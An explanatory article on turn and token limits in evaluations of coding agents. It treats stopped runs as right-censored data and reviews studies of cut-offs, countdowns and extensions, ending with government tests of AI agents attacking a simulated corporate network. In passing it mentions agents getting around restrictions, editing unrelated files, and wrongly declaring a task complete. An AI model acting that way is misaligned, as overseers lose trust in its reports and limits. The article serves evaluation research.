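# Turn limits and right-censoring in evaluations of coding agents

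## Turn limits, unfinished runs and right-censoring

A coding agent is a language model that uses software tools to read files, edit them and run programs until it signals that a programming task is finished. Researchers evaluate these agents by counting how many tasks they solve from a set, often bugs from real open-source projects. They usually stop an agent that takes too long, so they know that it had not finished by that point but not what it would have done next. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. They have handled this kind of data for decades in medicine, where a study may end while some patients are still alive, and in engineering, where a test may end before every machine part has failed. Evaluators of coding agents need to know how much limits change the ability they measure, and whether anyone can work out what the unfinished attempts would have produced.

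### Runs and turns

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It starts with the first call to the model and ends when the agent submits its work or the evaluator stops the run. The agent works in turns. In each turn, the model reads the history so far, calls a tool and receives the result.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its coding agent, gives a small example. A user asks the agent to fix failing tests. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. In the next, it reads the two relevant files. After that, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. The last turn contains only a short closing message.

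The number of turns in this run depends on the counting rule. Anthropic's turn cap counts only turns in which the agent uses a tool, which gives three. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts every response the model generates, as AISI's *Setting Limits* explains, which gives four. A cap of two under Anthropic's rule would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

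### Why evaluators stop runs

The main reason is money. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it sends the whole history again at every turn. Suppose that each turn adds *m* tokens to the history (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model reads *m* tokens at turn 1, 2*m* at turn 2 and so on. Over *T* turns it reads

*m* + 2*m* + … + *Tm* = *m* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2

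tokens, a formula that appears in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) as a way of working back from logged token totals to the tokens per turn, and from there to an estimate of what caching had saved. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. At 1,000 tokens per turn, a run of 50 turns reads 1.275 million tokens and a run of 100 turns reads 5.05 million, about four times as many. The late turns are the dear ones: the last ten of those hundred account for 955,000 tokens, the first ten for 55,000.

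Model providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. They store the history they have already processed and charge less when the model reads it again, typically a tenth of the normal price, according to *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026). At $3.00 per million fresh tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, the input for the 50-turn run costs about $0.52 instead of $3.83, and for the 100-turn run about $1.79 instead of $15.15. Even with caching, doubling the turns more than triples the cost. If the history stays a fixed size, cost grows only in proportion to the number of turns, as *Agentic Context Management* (2026) points out. Anthropic's agent partly limits the history by summarising older parts when the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, is nearly full. The summary may omit details from early in the run.

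Limits have uses beyond saving money. AISI recommends them because an agent can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing, and because a command can hang forever. AISI also keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens in some of its tests of hacking skill, partly because without it the newest models succeed so often that the tasks are no longer useful for comparing them.

### Kinds of limit

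A budget is a limit that the evaluator sets on a run, in turns, tokens, money or time. A turn limit, or cut-off, is the number of turns after which the evaluator stops the run. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a tournament in which models write programs that compete against each other, allows 30 turns for each round of editing and then ends the round automatically. Other evaluations combine several limits. In the hacking exercises studied in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct answer, overran its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

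A token limit can cover everything the model reads and writes, or only what it writes. The choice matters because most of what the model reads is resent history. How much an agent can do within a clock-time limit depends on how busy the provider's servers are, so Inspect also offers a limit on working time, which excludes most of the waiting. What a money limit allows depends on token prices. Output tokens cost the most, fresh input less and cached input least, so two runs with equal token totals can produce quite different bills, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) describes.

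Tokens and turns also don't convert at a fixed rate. At the 1,000 tokens per turn of the earlier example, a limit of 2.5 million total tokens allows 70 turns, and doubling it to 5 million allows only 99. Published evaluations are therefore hard to compare, because some set their limits in tokens and others in turns or minutes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limits of two benchmarks to tokens by measuring how many tokens an agent had used in the paper's own runs by the time the published turn or time limit would have applied. The result is an approximation that depends on whose runs supply the data.

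### Percentile cut-offs

One way to choose a turn limit is to use a percentile cut-off. The evaluator first runs the agent without a limit on a set of tasks and records how many turns each of these baseline runs takes. The evaluator then sets the limit at a chosen percentile of those lengths. At the 75th percentile, for example, about a quarter of the baseline runs are longer than the limit.

Gao and Peng (2026), in *More with Less*, did this with three models from 2025 and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. The 75th percentile was 63.75 turns for Claude 4 Sonnet, which in practice meant a limit of 64. It was 44.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66.25 for GPT 4.1. The number varies by model and would also change with a harder set of tasks. The calculation uses only the lengths of the runs, so it doesn't distinguish long runs that would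 never succeed from those that succeed slowly. Much of the later argument depends on which kind makes up the longest quarter.

The evaluator must also decide whether to tell the agent about the turn limit. Under a silent limit, the agent works as if its turns were unlimited until the evaluator stops it. Under an announced limit, the agent receives reminders while it works; Gao and Peng added a line to every tool result giving the number of turns left. Such reminders can change the agent's behavior from the first turn. It may skip a check, or submit a patch (a proposed change to the code) that it would otherwise have kept improving.

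### How a run ends

A run can end with a correct or incorrect submission. It can also end because the evaluator stops it at the limit, something crashes, or the history no longer fits into the context window. Occasionally, a model refuses the task.

The usual score has only two values, success and failure. Gao and Peng distinguish a valid patch, an invalid patch and no patch, and count the last two as failures. To work out the effect of a silent limit, they treat a run that reaches it as producing an empty patch, and therefore as a failure. Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced when it hits a limit. A half-finished repair seldom passes the tests, and according to AISI's documentation these runs are "nearly always" marked incorrect.

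Evaluations handle crashes and full context windows less uniformly. AISI's *Handling Errors* lets the evaluator decide whether to score a crashed run or count it as missing data. Some evaluations end the run when the context window is full, while in others the software summarises the history and the agent continues.

An agent that submits a wrong patch thus receives the same zero as one that the evaluator stops one turn before a correct patch. The evaluator knows that the first agent failed, but knows only that the second had not yet succeeded when it was stopped.

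### Right-censoring

Minitab's *What is censored data?* illustrates right-censoring with a test of five fan belts. Three break, after 67, 76 and 104 hours, and the other two are still running when the engineer ends the test at 110 hours. Those two would have lasted more than 110 hours, but nobody knows how much more. Recording 110 hours as their lifetime would understate it, and throwing them out would discard the two longest-lasting belts.

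Right-censoring means knowing only that an event had not happened by the time observation stopped. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wang, Li and Reddy, 2017) defines an event time for each subject and a censoring time, when observation ends. The observer sees only the earlier of the two and which one it was. For a coding agent, the event is usually solving the task, so a longer time to the event is worse, unlike for a belt, where the event is breaking. The event can also be something undesirable, such as the agent's first attempt to get around a restriction.

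Ten invented runs by one agent show how this works. The evaluator sets a limit of 50 turns without telling the agent. The last column contains information the evaluator never sees.

| Run | What the evaluator sees | What would happen without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct patch at turn 14 | the same |
| B | correct patch at turn 22 | the same |
| C | wrong patch at turn 22 | the same |
| D | correct patch at turn 30 | the same |
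| E | wrong patch at turn 35 | the same |
| F | correct patch at turn 41 | the same |
| G | forced stop at turn 50 | correct patch at turn 58 |
| H | forced stop at turn 50 | wrong patch at turn 70 |
| I | forced stop at turn 50 | correct patch at turn 90 |
| J | forced stop at turn 50 | wrong patch at turn 120 |

Run D has an event time of 30. Run G has an event time of 58, but the evaluator knows only that it did not solve its task in the first 50 turns. Runs G, H, I and J are all right-censored at turn 50 and look the same to the evaluator.

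Runs C and E, by contrast, ended when the agent submitted a wrong patch, so longer observation could not turn them into successes. A wrong submission is a competing event, meaning one that rules out the event under study. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives a medical example. In a study of how many breast cancer patients go on to develop ovarian cancer, some patients die first. It would be a mistake to treat them like patients who are alive and well when the study closes, because further observation could not show ovarian cancer in them.

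Whether a crash counts as censoring depends on its cause. If the provider's server fails, the run is censored because the evaluator can no longer observe it, much as a clinical study loses track of a patient who moves away. If the agent breaks the machine it is working on, the crash is closer to a competing event.

The hazard at a given turn is the chance that an event happens at that turn, provided that it has not happened before and the run is still going. At turn 22, nine of the ten runs are still going and one of them solves its task, so the hazard of solving is 1 in 9. At turn 30, one of the seven remaining runs solves its task, so the hazard is 1 in 7. At turn 41 it is 1 in 5. The hazard rises because one run succeeds each time while fewer runs remain. The evaluator has no data on the hazard after turn 50. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of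 step-by-step hazard for agents in episodes of at most 20 steps. Textbooks that measure time continuously define the hazard as a rate instead.

### Two questions about bias

The solve rate at a budget is the share of runs that solve their task within that budget. In the table, the solve rate at 50 turns is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Because the limit was silent, the evaluator can also use the same runs to calculate the solve rate at any smaller budget; at 25 turns it is 20%. The eventual solve rate is the share of runs that would solve their task if left to stop by themselves. Here it is 60%, because two of the four stopped runs, G and I, would have succeeded. The evaluator, who cannot see the last column, knows only that the eventual solve rate is between 40%, if all four stopped runs would have failed, and 80%, if all four would have succeeded.

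Censoring does not bias the 40% score as an estimate of how often this agent succeeds within 50 turns, because the evaluator watched every run up to turn 50 and knows which ones had succeeded by then. (The small sample of ten runs is a separate problem.) As an estimate of how often the agent would succeed if left to finish, 40% is too low by 20 percentage points. People who disagree about whether turn limits bias evaluations are often answering different questions, so both sides can be right.

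A turn limit that the agent isn't told about can only lead to an undercount of successes, because allowing more turns can add successes but not remove them. An announced limit can bias the count in either direction because it can change how the agent works. Reminders of the limit may make the agent more focused, so that it solves more tasks than it would without a limit, or they may make it rush and fail tasks it would otherwise have solved well within the limit.

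The relevant solve rate depends on how the result will be used. A company that will cap its agent at 50 turns needs the solve rate at 50 turns. Someone assessing whether a model could carry out a dangerous task for a patient, well-funded user has more reason to care about the eventual solve rate, or at least the rate at a much larger turn budget.

Four views of turn limits have grown up around these questions:

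- A well-chosen limit costs little: Gao and Peng recommend a cut-off at about the 75th percentile, which in their judgement saves a good deal of money for a small loss in solved tasks.
- Limits hide what agents can do: according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, fixed budgets can make agents look weaker than they are, and newer models especially.
- Every score belongs to its budget: McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report success as a function of the computing power an agent may use, rather than as a single number.
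- Cut-off runs are censored data: on this view a forced stop is an unfinished observation rather than a failure, and calls for the tools of survival statistics, such as the Kaplan-Meier estimator in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*.

The four views overlap. AISI also wants capability reported as a curve, and its analysts already write of "token-censored success rates". The first two views disagree most, partly because they have different agents in mind. Gao and Peng advise people who will deploy an agent under a limit, whereas AISI is worried about what a model might do for someone who sets no limit.

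## The view that a cut-off at the 75th percentile costs little

The view that a turn limit can save money with little loss of performance rests mainly on one experiment, which Gao and Peng of ByteDance presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026. A short subsection of their paper also gives the figures needed to calculate how many successes such a limit cuts off when the agent doesn't know about it, and that number is considerably larger than the main loss the paper reports.

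### The experiment

Gao and Peng randomly sampled 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, keeping each project's share roughly constant, so 47 of the 100 come from the web framework Django. They gave the tasks to TRAE Agent, ByteDance's open-source coding agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 4.1. In the baseline, each run continued until the agent called a "task done" tool.

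They then repeated all 100 tasks under announced limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's baseline, with the countdown of remaining turns shown after every tool result. A task counted as solved if the patch passed the benchmark's tests. The agent had up to three attempts to produce a patch, and the first patch it produced was final, even if it was wrong.

It is unclear how the three attempts worked under a turn limit. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 19 turns, 63 tasks ended without a patch. Three full attempts at each of those tasks would have taken 3,591 turns, but the paper reports only 1,749 for all 100 tasks. Either an agent that ran out of turns got no second attempt, or the total leaves out turns from earlier attempts.

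### Results with the countdown

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75 solved, $585 | 63 solved, $408 | 62 solved, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71 solved, $447 | 65 solved, $129 | 57 solved, $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63 solved, $384 | 52 solved, $82 | 57 solved, $163 |
| 25th percentile | 60 solved, $313 | 26 solved, $51 | 49 solved, $120 |

Gao and Peng call a turn limit at the 75th percentile a "sweet spot". With this limit, Claude 4 Sonnet solved four fewer tasks than without a limit and GPT 4.1 solved five fewer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two more. Costs fell by 24%, 38% and 68% respectively.

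Tighter limits reduced performance more, especially for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved only 26 tasks with a limit at the 25th percentile. Gao and Peng describe this as a threshold effect and contrast it with the gradual decline of the other two models. Part of the contrast arises because the same percentile is a harsher limit for a model whose runs vary more in length. Claude's 25th percentile is 44 turns, or 85% of its median of 52, while Gemini's is 19 turns, or two thirds of its median of 28.5.

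Gemini's saving at the 75th percentile was unusually large because most of its baseline spending had gone on a few very long runs with enormous histories. With the limit, it took 1,117 fewer turns and read 156 million fewer input tokens. That is about 139,000 tokens for every turn saved, compared with about 30,000 per turn in the limited runs. Google also charged twice as much per input token once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens. A much looser limit would probably have cut off many of the same runs.

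Whether losing four tasks is acceptable depends on what a solved task is worth. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the limit saved $138, or about $35 for each task lost, while the average solved task in the baseline cost $7.80. That trade is worthwhile for anyone who values a fix at less than $35. But Gao and Peng switched off prompt caching to compare the models evenly, and most real deployments use it. Kumar and Pandey found that ignoring the cache overstates an agent's cost about sevenfold when caching works almost perfectly. If Claude had read 98.6% of its input from the cache at a tenth of the price, as the agents in their sample would have, the baseline would have cost about $90 and the limited runs about $71. The limit would still have saved about a fifth, but that is only $19, or roughly $5 for each lost task, which is about the cost of a few minutes of a programmer's time.

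### The one-time extension

Gao and Peng also tried a turn limit that can be extended once. The agent starts with a lower limit and sees the usual countdown. If it runs out of turns before finishing, it gets a message granting a fixed number of extra turns. With Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, an agent could start with 52 turns, the 50th percentile, and receive 12 more, for a total of 64, the 75th percentile.

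With this version, Claude solved 70 tasks, Gemini 64 and GPT 4.1 59, compared with 71, 65 and 57 under a fixed limit at the 75th percentile. It cost 12% to 24% less. With an extension from the 25th to the 50th percentile, the models solved 64, 55 and 57 tasks, compared with 63, 52 and 57 under a fixed limit at the 50th, and the cost was again lower for every model. Gao and Peng conclude that extensions should be the default.

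If the extension saves money, it does so because an agent told that it has 52 turns works differently from one told that it has 64. The explanation given for the saving is that a fixed limit gives too many turns to easy tasks. That can't be quite right, because an agent under a fixed limit can submit as soon as it likes, and unused turns cost nothing. With the extension, an agent that knew about neither scheme would work past turn 52 and stop at turn 64, exactly as it would under a fixed limit of 64, so the two schemes would produce the same patches at the same cost.

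### Agents that lose their way

Two case studies in the paper suggest a reason for that difference. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fix a class in the mathematics library SymPy whose constructor mishandled arguments that were already instances of the class. With a limit at the 75th percentile, the agent found the cause, added a single check, wrote a regression test and finished in 35 turns. Without a limit, it misread an ambiguous error message and spent dozens of turns rewriting the constructor. Each rewrite introduced new errors, which the agent then tried to fix, eventually by editing unrelated files. It submitted a wrong patch after 82 turns.

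The other case compares a fixed limit with an extension. Claude 4 Sonnet had to make a group of Django classes easier to save and reload. When it was told at the start that it had 64 turns, it surveyed the code, then spent more than 30 turns debugging one test script that covered 15 classes at once. It ran out of turns before producing a patch. When it was told that it had 52 turns, it went straight to the relevant files and changed the classes one at a time. It had made all the changes by turn 52, and used the 12 turns added by the extension to run the tests and submit.

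Gao and Peng attribute the better runs to "focused urgency" and the worse ones to the freedom to get lost. The transcripts fit that description, but Gao and Peng chose these tasks because the constrained agent had succeeded and the other had failed, and a single pair of runs can differ that way by luck. They did repeat each case ten times. On the SymPy task the agent succeeded eight times with the limit and four times without it; on the Django task it succeeded four times with the extension and twice with the fixed limit. Neither difference is statistically significant. If the limit had no effect on the SymPy task, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

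### The same limits without the countdown

To measure the countdown's effect, Gao and Peng compared it with a silent limit. A silent limit doesn't affect an agent until it stops the run, so they could reuse the baseline runs instead of running new ones. They relabelled as a failure every success that had taken more turns than the limit allowed. At the 75th percentile, this leaves 63 solved tasks for Claude 4 Sonnet, 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54 for GPT 4.1. These are losses of 12, 9 and 8 tasks, compared with a loss of 4, a gain of 2 and a loss of 5 with the countdown.

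The relabelled results also show how often runs of different lengths succeed. For each limit, the paper gives the number of tasks solved and the number left without a patch, which is the number of baseline runs longer than the limit. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 73 of the 100 runs took more than 44 turns. The other 27 had finished by then, and 24 of them solved their task. By turn 52, 52 runs had finished and 46 had succeeded, so 22 of the 25 runs that ended in between were successes. The same subtraction for the other limits gives the following counts.

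| Length of the baseline run | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to the 25th percentile | 24 of 27 solved | 20 of 27 solved | 24 of 29 solved |
| 25th to 50th | 22 of 25 solved | 19 of 24 solved | 16 of 23 solved |
| 50th to 75th | 17 of 23 solved | 15 of 24 solved | 14 of 24 solved |
| beyond the 75th | 12 of 25 solved | 9 of 25 solved | 8 of 24 solved |

The case for a limit depends on long runs succeeding less often, and they do. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 89% of the tasks on which it finished quickest and 48% of those on which it took longest. But across the three models, 29 of the 74 runs beyond the cut-off ended in a correct patch, so an evaluator who assumed that all of them would fail would be wrong in 39% of cases.

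The relabelling probably overstates the unavoidable loss from a silent limit, because it assumes that a stopped agent submits nothing, when a correct patch may already be in the files. *Termination Lag* (2026) compared five models on three benchmarks and found that the median solved run spends between 35% and 60% of its steps, depending on the setting, after the agent first has a correct patch. Most of those steps are checking and exploring, though occasionally a later edit breaks the fix. Some of Claude's 12 late successes may therefore have had a correct patch by turn 64. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed the 75th-percentile cut-off on recorded runs of a newer model and found that submitting whatever patch existed at the limit avoided much of the loss.

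### The loss formula

Let *c* be the share of runs that a silent limit cuts off, and *s* the share of those runs that would have succeeded. If the evaluator scores every stopped run as a failure, the limit removes exactly the successes among the runs it cuts off and leaves the rest untouched. So

loss in solve rate = *c* × *s*

The product *c* × *s* is 12 points for Claude 4 Sonnet (25% × 48%), 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (25% × 36%), and 8 points for GPT 4.1 (24% × 33%).

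A 75th-percentile cut-off fixes *c* at about 25%. Since *s* cannot exceed 100%, the loss cannot exceed about 25 percentage points, however good the agent is at finishing late. A percentile cut-off is safe in this sense, which is a real advantage over a round number such as 50 turns.

The guarantee covers only the runs from which the evaluator calculated the percentile. Gao and Peng set and tested their limits on the same 100 tasks, so it held automatically for them. If someone applies Claude's 64-turn limit to harder tasks or to another model, *c* can take any value, and the loss can be as large as the whole solve rate. For example, if 60% of runs need more than 64 turns and half of those would succeed, the loss is 30 points.

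Differences of this size are common. In the published runs that Kumar and Pandey analysed, the median was 60 turns for one combination of model and agent software and 134 for another. A limit of 64 would have stopped between a quarter and a half of the runs in the first group and more than three quarters in the second. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET*, report a proportionally larger gap between two models using the same agent software on the same set of tasks. Mini-SWE-Agent made an average of 13 calls per patch on the tasks it solved with GPT-5-mini, and 62 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A limit that stopped very few of GPT-5-mini's successful runs could stop most of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

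Even with the same model and tasks, the wording of a task can affect how often a turn limit stops a run. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, describing each in twelve ways, for a total of 2,700 runs. An initial limit of 60 turns stopped 112 of them. Smékal ran those again with a limit of 120, and 108 "completed successfully". (The second runs started afresh, so some may have been shorter by chance.) In the formula, *c* was only 4% but *s* was about 96%, for a loss of roughly 4 points. Almost every stopped run was worth continuing because Kimi K3 nearly always solved most of these tasks. The limit also distorted Smékal's comparison of the descriptions, because runs with brief descriptions took more turns and were stopped more often.

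On other tasks, a larger budget helps less. *Codoku* (2026) tests agents on puzzles in which they fill blank cells in a program. With double the limits on time, money and requests, GPT 5.6 Sol, a much more recent model than those in Gao and Peng's study, solved just eight more of 54 cases. An evaluator can calculate *c* from a baseline's turn counts, but can learn *s* only by letting at least some runs continue past the cut-off.

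### Why an announced limit changes the run

A silent turn limit only hides the end of a run, whereas an announced limit changes the run's length and chance of success. The model reads the first countdown before choosing its next action, and every later action builds on that choice. For this reason, Yang and colleagues left Gao and Peng's extension out of their replay. The message that grants more turns changes what follows, and that effect can't be determined from old recordings.

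The change that Gao and Peng measured is therefore the sum of two effects. One is the loss of runs that would have succeeded after the limit, which the relabelled baseline gives. The other is the change in how the agent works. For Claude 4 Sonnet at the 75th percentile, a loss of 12 tasks and a gain of 8 make up the net loss of 4. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a loss of 9 and a gain of 11 produce the net gain of 2, and for GPT 4.1 a loss of 8 and a gain of 3 leave it 5 down. At the 25th percentile, the countdown recovered 36 of the 51 tasks that Claude would have lost under a silent limit, but only 6 of Gemini's 43. (The gains include some luck, because the runs with a countdown were new ones.)

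The 75th-percentile limit loses few successes mostly because the agent sees a countdown. Across the three models, the limit loses 29 successes out of 200 when the agent isn't told about it and 7 when it is. An evaluator who uses the same percentile without the reminders should expect the larger loss.

The countdown also changes how runs fail. Under the silent limit, 25 of Claude's runs end without a patch, compared with only 3 under the countdown. But Claude solves only 8 more tasks with the countdown, so most of the additional patches are wrong. With GPT 4.1, 21 more tasks end in a patch, but only 3 more end in a correct one. A wrong patch can be worse for a user than no patch, because it may pass for a finished repair until somebody tests it.

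Other researchers have seen agents use up their budgets without finishing when they had no countdown. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), which set a limit of 120 commands, added a running count of commands used because agents without one tended to explore until the budget ran out and submit nothing. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports a similar problem in agents that search the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its searches on a brute-force plan and failed to answer when it wasn't told its remaining budget. When it was told, it chose different strategies for large and small budgets. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the model that improved under Gao and Peng's limit, so the improvement has a plausible mechanism, though the evidence for it is thin.

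An agent that knows its budget may still use it badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate at each step how much more budget they would need. Across five leading models, skill at estimating this correlated only weakly with general ability, at about 0.35. So the gain from a countdown in one model poorly predicts the gain in another, even a stronger one.

### A stated budget that nobody enforces

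Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, came close to separating the announcement of a limit from its enforcement. They gave agents between 2.6 and 5.6 million items to process, such as pairs of search queries and products whose relevance the agent had to judge. The budget was ten hours and 5 million tokens, with cached tokens counting for less and output tokens for more. This was far too little for a model to read every item, so the agent had to build something less compute-intensive, such as a program or a small trained model. It could check its remaining budget at any time, and it was told in its instructions that the run would stop when it reached either limit.

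Ten models attempted three such tasks twice each. Of the 60 runs, 21 ended when the token budget ran out, eight of them without the required output file. One agent, running on GPT 5.6 Sol, wrote that it should watch the budget, then launched a script to label thousands of items one call at a time and ran out of tokens soon afterwards.

Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 stopped runs with the same stated budget but without stopping them. Originally, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieves when it answers a sample of items one by one. When the new runs replaced the 21 stopped ones, 47 of the 60 did, so by this measure enforcing the limit made almost no difference.

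The measure is coarse, however, because a run can improve greatly and still fall short. On a task of telling AI-written text from human writing, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929, above its score when reading texts one by one. GPT 5.6 Sol rose from 0.500 to 0.800. On the product task, it gained only 0.074 and still reached about half of its item-by-item score. Lifting the limit could not have helped 39 of the 60 runs, because they had ended voluntarily. In one, the agent mistook the first 49 lines of its input for the whole file and declared the task complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

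These results suggest that a limit can barely affect the overall ranking of success and failure while hiding most of what a particular model can do on a particular task. However, the agents still worked under a stated budget, so their scores measure how they perform when they overrun it, which may differ from how they would perform without one.

### How little 100 tasks can resolve

Gao and Peng ran each setting once per task, but agents' results vary from run to run. With no limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the SymPy task in four of ten attempts, so its baseline result for that task could easily have been the opposite. Gao and Peng acknowledge that three to five runs per task would have been better but say they could not afford them.

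Yang and colleagues measured this kind of noise by comparing independent runs of the same agents on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Scaled to 100 tasks, their standard errors for a difference in solve rate are 3.5 to 4.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends 7 to 9 points in each direction. The changes that Gao and Peng found at the 75th percentile (−4, +2 and −5 points) are well within that margin. Claude's true loss could be zero or more than ten points, and Gemini may not have gained at all. Averaging the three models narrows the uncertainty slightly, giving a mean change of −2.3 points and a plausible range from a loss of about seven to a gain of two or three. The differences of one or two tasks between fixed limits and extensions are too small to interpret. By Yang and colleagues' calculation, detecting a 2-point change with independent runs would take 1,184 tasks, and SWE-bench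 Verified has 500.

The relabelled baseline is more reliable because it compares each run with a shortened version of itself, which avoids chance differences between separate runs. Claude's loss of 12 tasks in 100 has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 20 points, which excludes zero. The share of late runs that succeed is much less certain. Claude's 12 of 25 is compatible with a rate between 28% and 69%, and GPT 4.1's 8 of 24 with a rate between 16% and 55%. These samples are too small to tell whether one model makes better use of its late turns than the other.

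### Stopping on evidence instead of a count

Guo and colleagues' method, EET, uses more than a run's length to decide when to stop it. Before the test, it builds a library of short summaries of tasks the agent has solved, taken from a different set. For each new task, it retrieves the most similar summary and shows it to the agent. After each edit or test, the agent rates its confidence that the patch is sufficient from 0 to 100, and stops if the score exceeds 90. If an agent normally writes several candidate patches and picks one, EET also stops it from writing more when a patch scores above 90 or below 40. Among the agents whose scores Guo and colleagues checked, 64% to 93% of patches rated above 90 passed the tests, compared with 9% to 14% of those rated below 40.

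EET cut costs on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by an average of 31.8% across six combinations of agent and model, and lowered the solve rate by at most 0.2 points. Guo and colleagues compared EET with Gao and Peng's extension from the 25th to the 50th percentile, using turn counts from the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The extension cut costs by 41.4% but lowered the solve rate by 10.7 points.

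Those averages cover different agents. One of the three, Agentless, has no turns to limit because it follows a fixed sequence of steps, so the extension's average covers only four combinations. On the same four, EET saved about 26% and left the solve rate almost unchanged. The extension saved more in all four but lowered the solve rate by 8.8 to 13 points.

Guo and colleagues' result is closer to a replication of Gao and Peng's work than a refutation. Gao and Peng found that the extension did as well as or better than a fixed limit at the 50th percentile, whereas Guo and colleagues compared it with no limit. Gao and Peng's agents also lost 11, 8 and 5 points at this setting compared with their own unlimited baseline. Guo and colleagues did not test the looser 75th-percentile limit that Gao and Peng recommend, so their result shows only that the tighter version lowers scores substantially.

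Part of EET's advantage comes from its retrieved summaries rather than from stopping at the right time. When Guo and colleagues removed the summaries from one combination, TRAE Agent with GPT-5-mini, and kept the confidence rule, the solve rate fell by 10.4 points. The turn-limit extension had lowered the same agent's solve rate by 10 points. The summaries describe where similar bugs have turned up before, so an agent that has them can stop sooner with less risk of leaving the bug unsolved.

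## The view that budget limits hide what agents can do

Gao and Peng could set their limits from the same agent's earlier runs on the same tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network has no such runs, and the tasks of most interest are those that no earlier model finished. AISI argues that fixed budgets mislead most in this situation, because agents run out of budget first on the longest and hardest tasks.

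### Late successes in hacking tasks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes a study by AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. Each organisation tested models released up to November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Software summarised the older history so that runs could continue.

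AISI's agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. In that example, the budget doubles 4.6 times and each doubling adds 5.4 percentage points, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

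Single runs were affordable. At AISI they cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At Irregular, most of the hard tasks cost up to $20 per run and a few approached $100. Evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several runs of each.

To decide how much to spend, Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high with a very small budget, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the budget at which it is lowest. That budget suits someone who is paying for successes, but it is a poor limit for measuring ability. A larger budget produces additional successes that the smaller one hides, though they cost more than the average success.

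The study covers only hacking, and its samples are large enough to show the rise but too small for precise estimates of the success rates. AISI also notes that results from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, suggest that the rise may not continue for all software engineering tasks.

### The Last Ones

One example is The Last Ones, an exercise in which an agent attacks a simulated corporate network. The agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours, and later raised the estimate to about 20.

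AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 9.8 steps with the smaller budget and about 16 with the larger one. No model completed every step, and the best run stopped after 22.

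In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, has since completed the exercise too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports one success in ten for Kimi K3 and six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models.

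No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones on a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have measured a solve rate of zero for a model that succeeds in more than half of its runs at 100 million. Counting completed steps reduces this problem because it captures progress in unfinished runs. At 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 was already well ahead of GPT-4o, which averaged 1.7 steps.

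A large budget probably helps more in this exercise than it would in a real attack. The simulated network has no active defenders, and AISI does not penalise an agent for actions that would trigger an alert. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. On a monitored network, an agent that keeps trying for 100 million tokens gives the defenders more chances to notice it.

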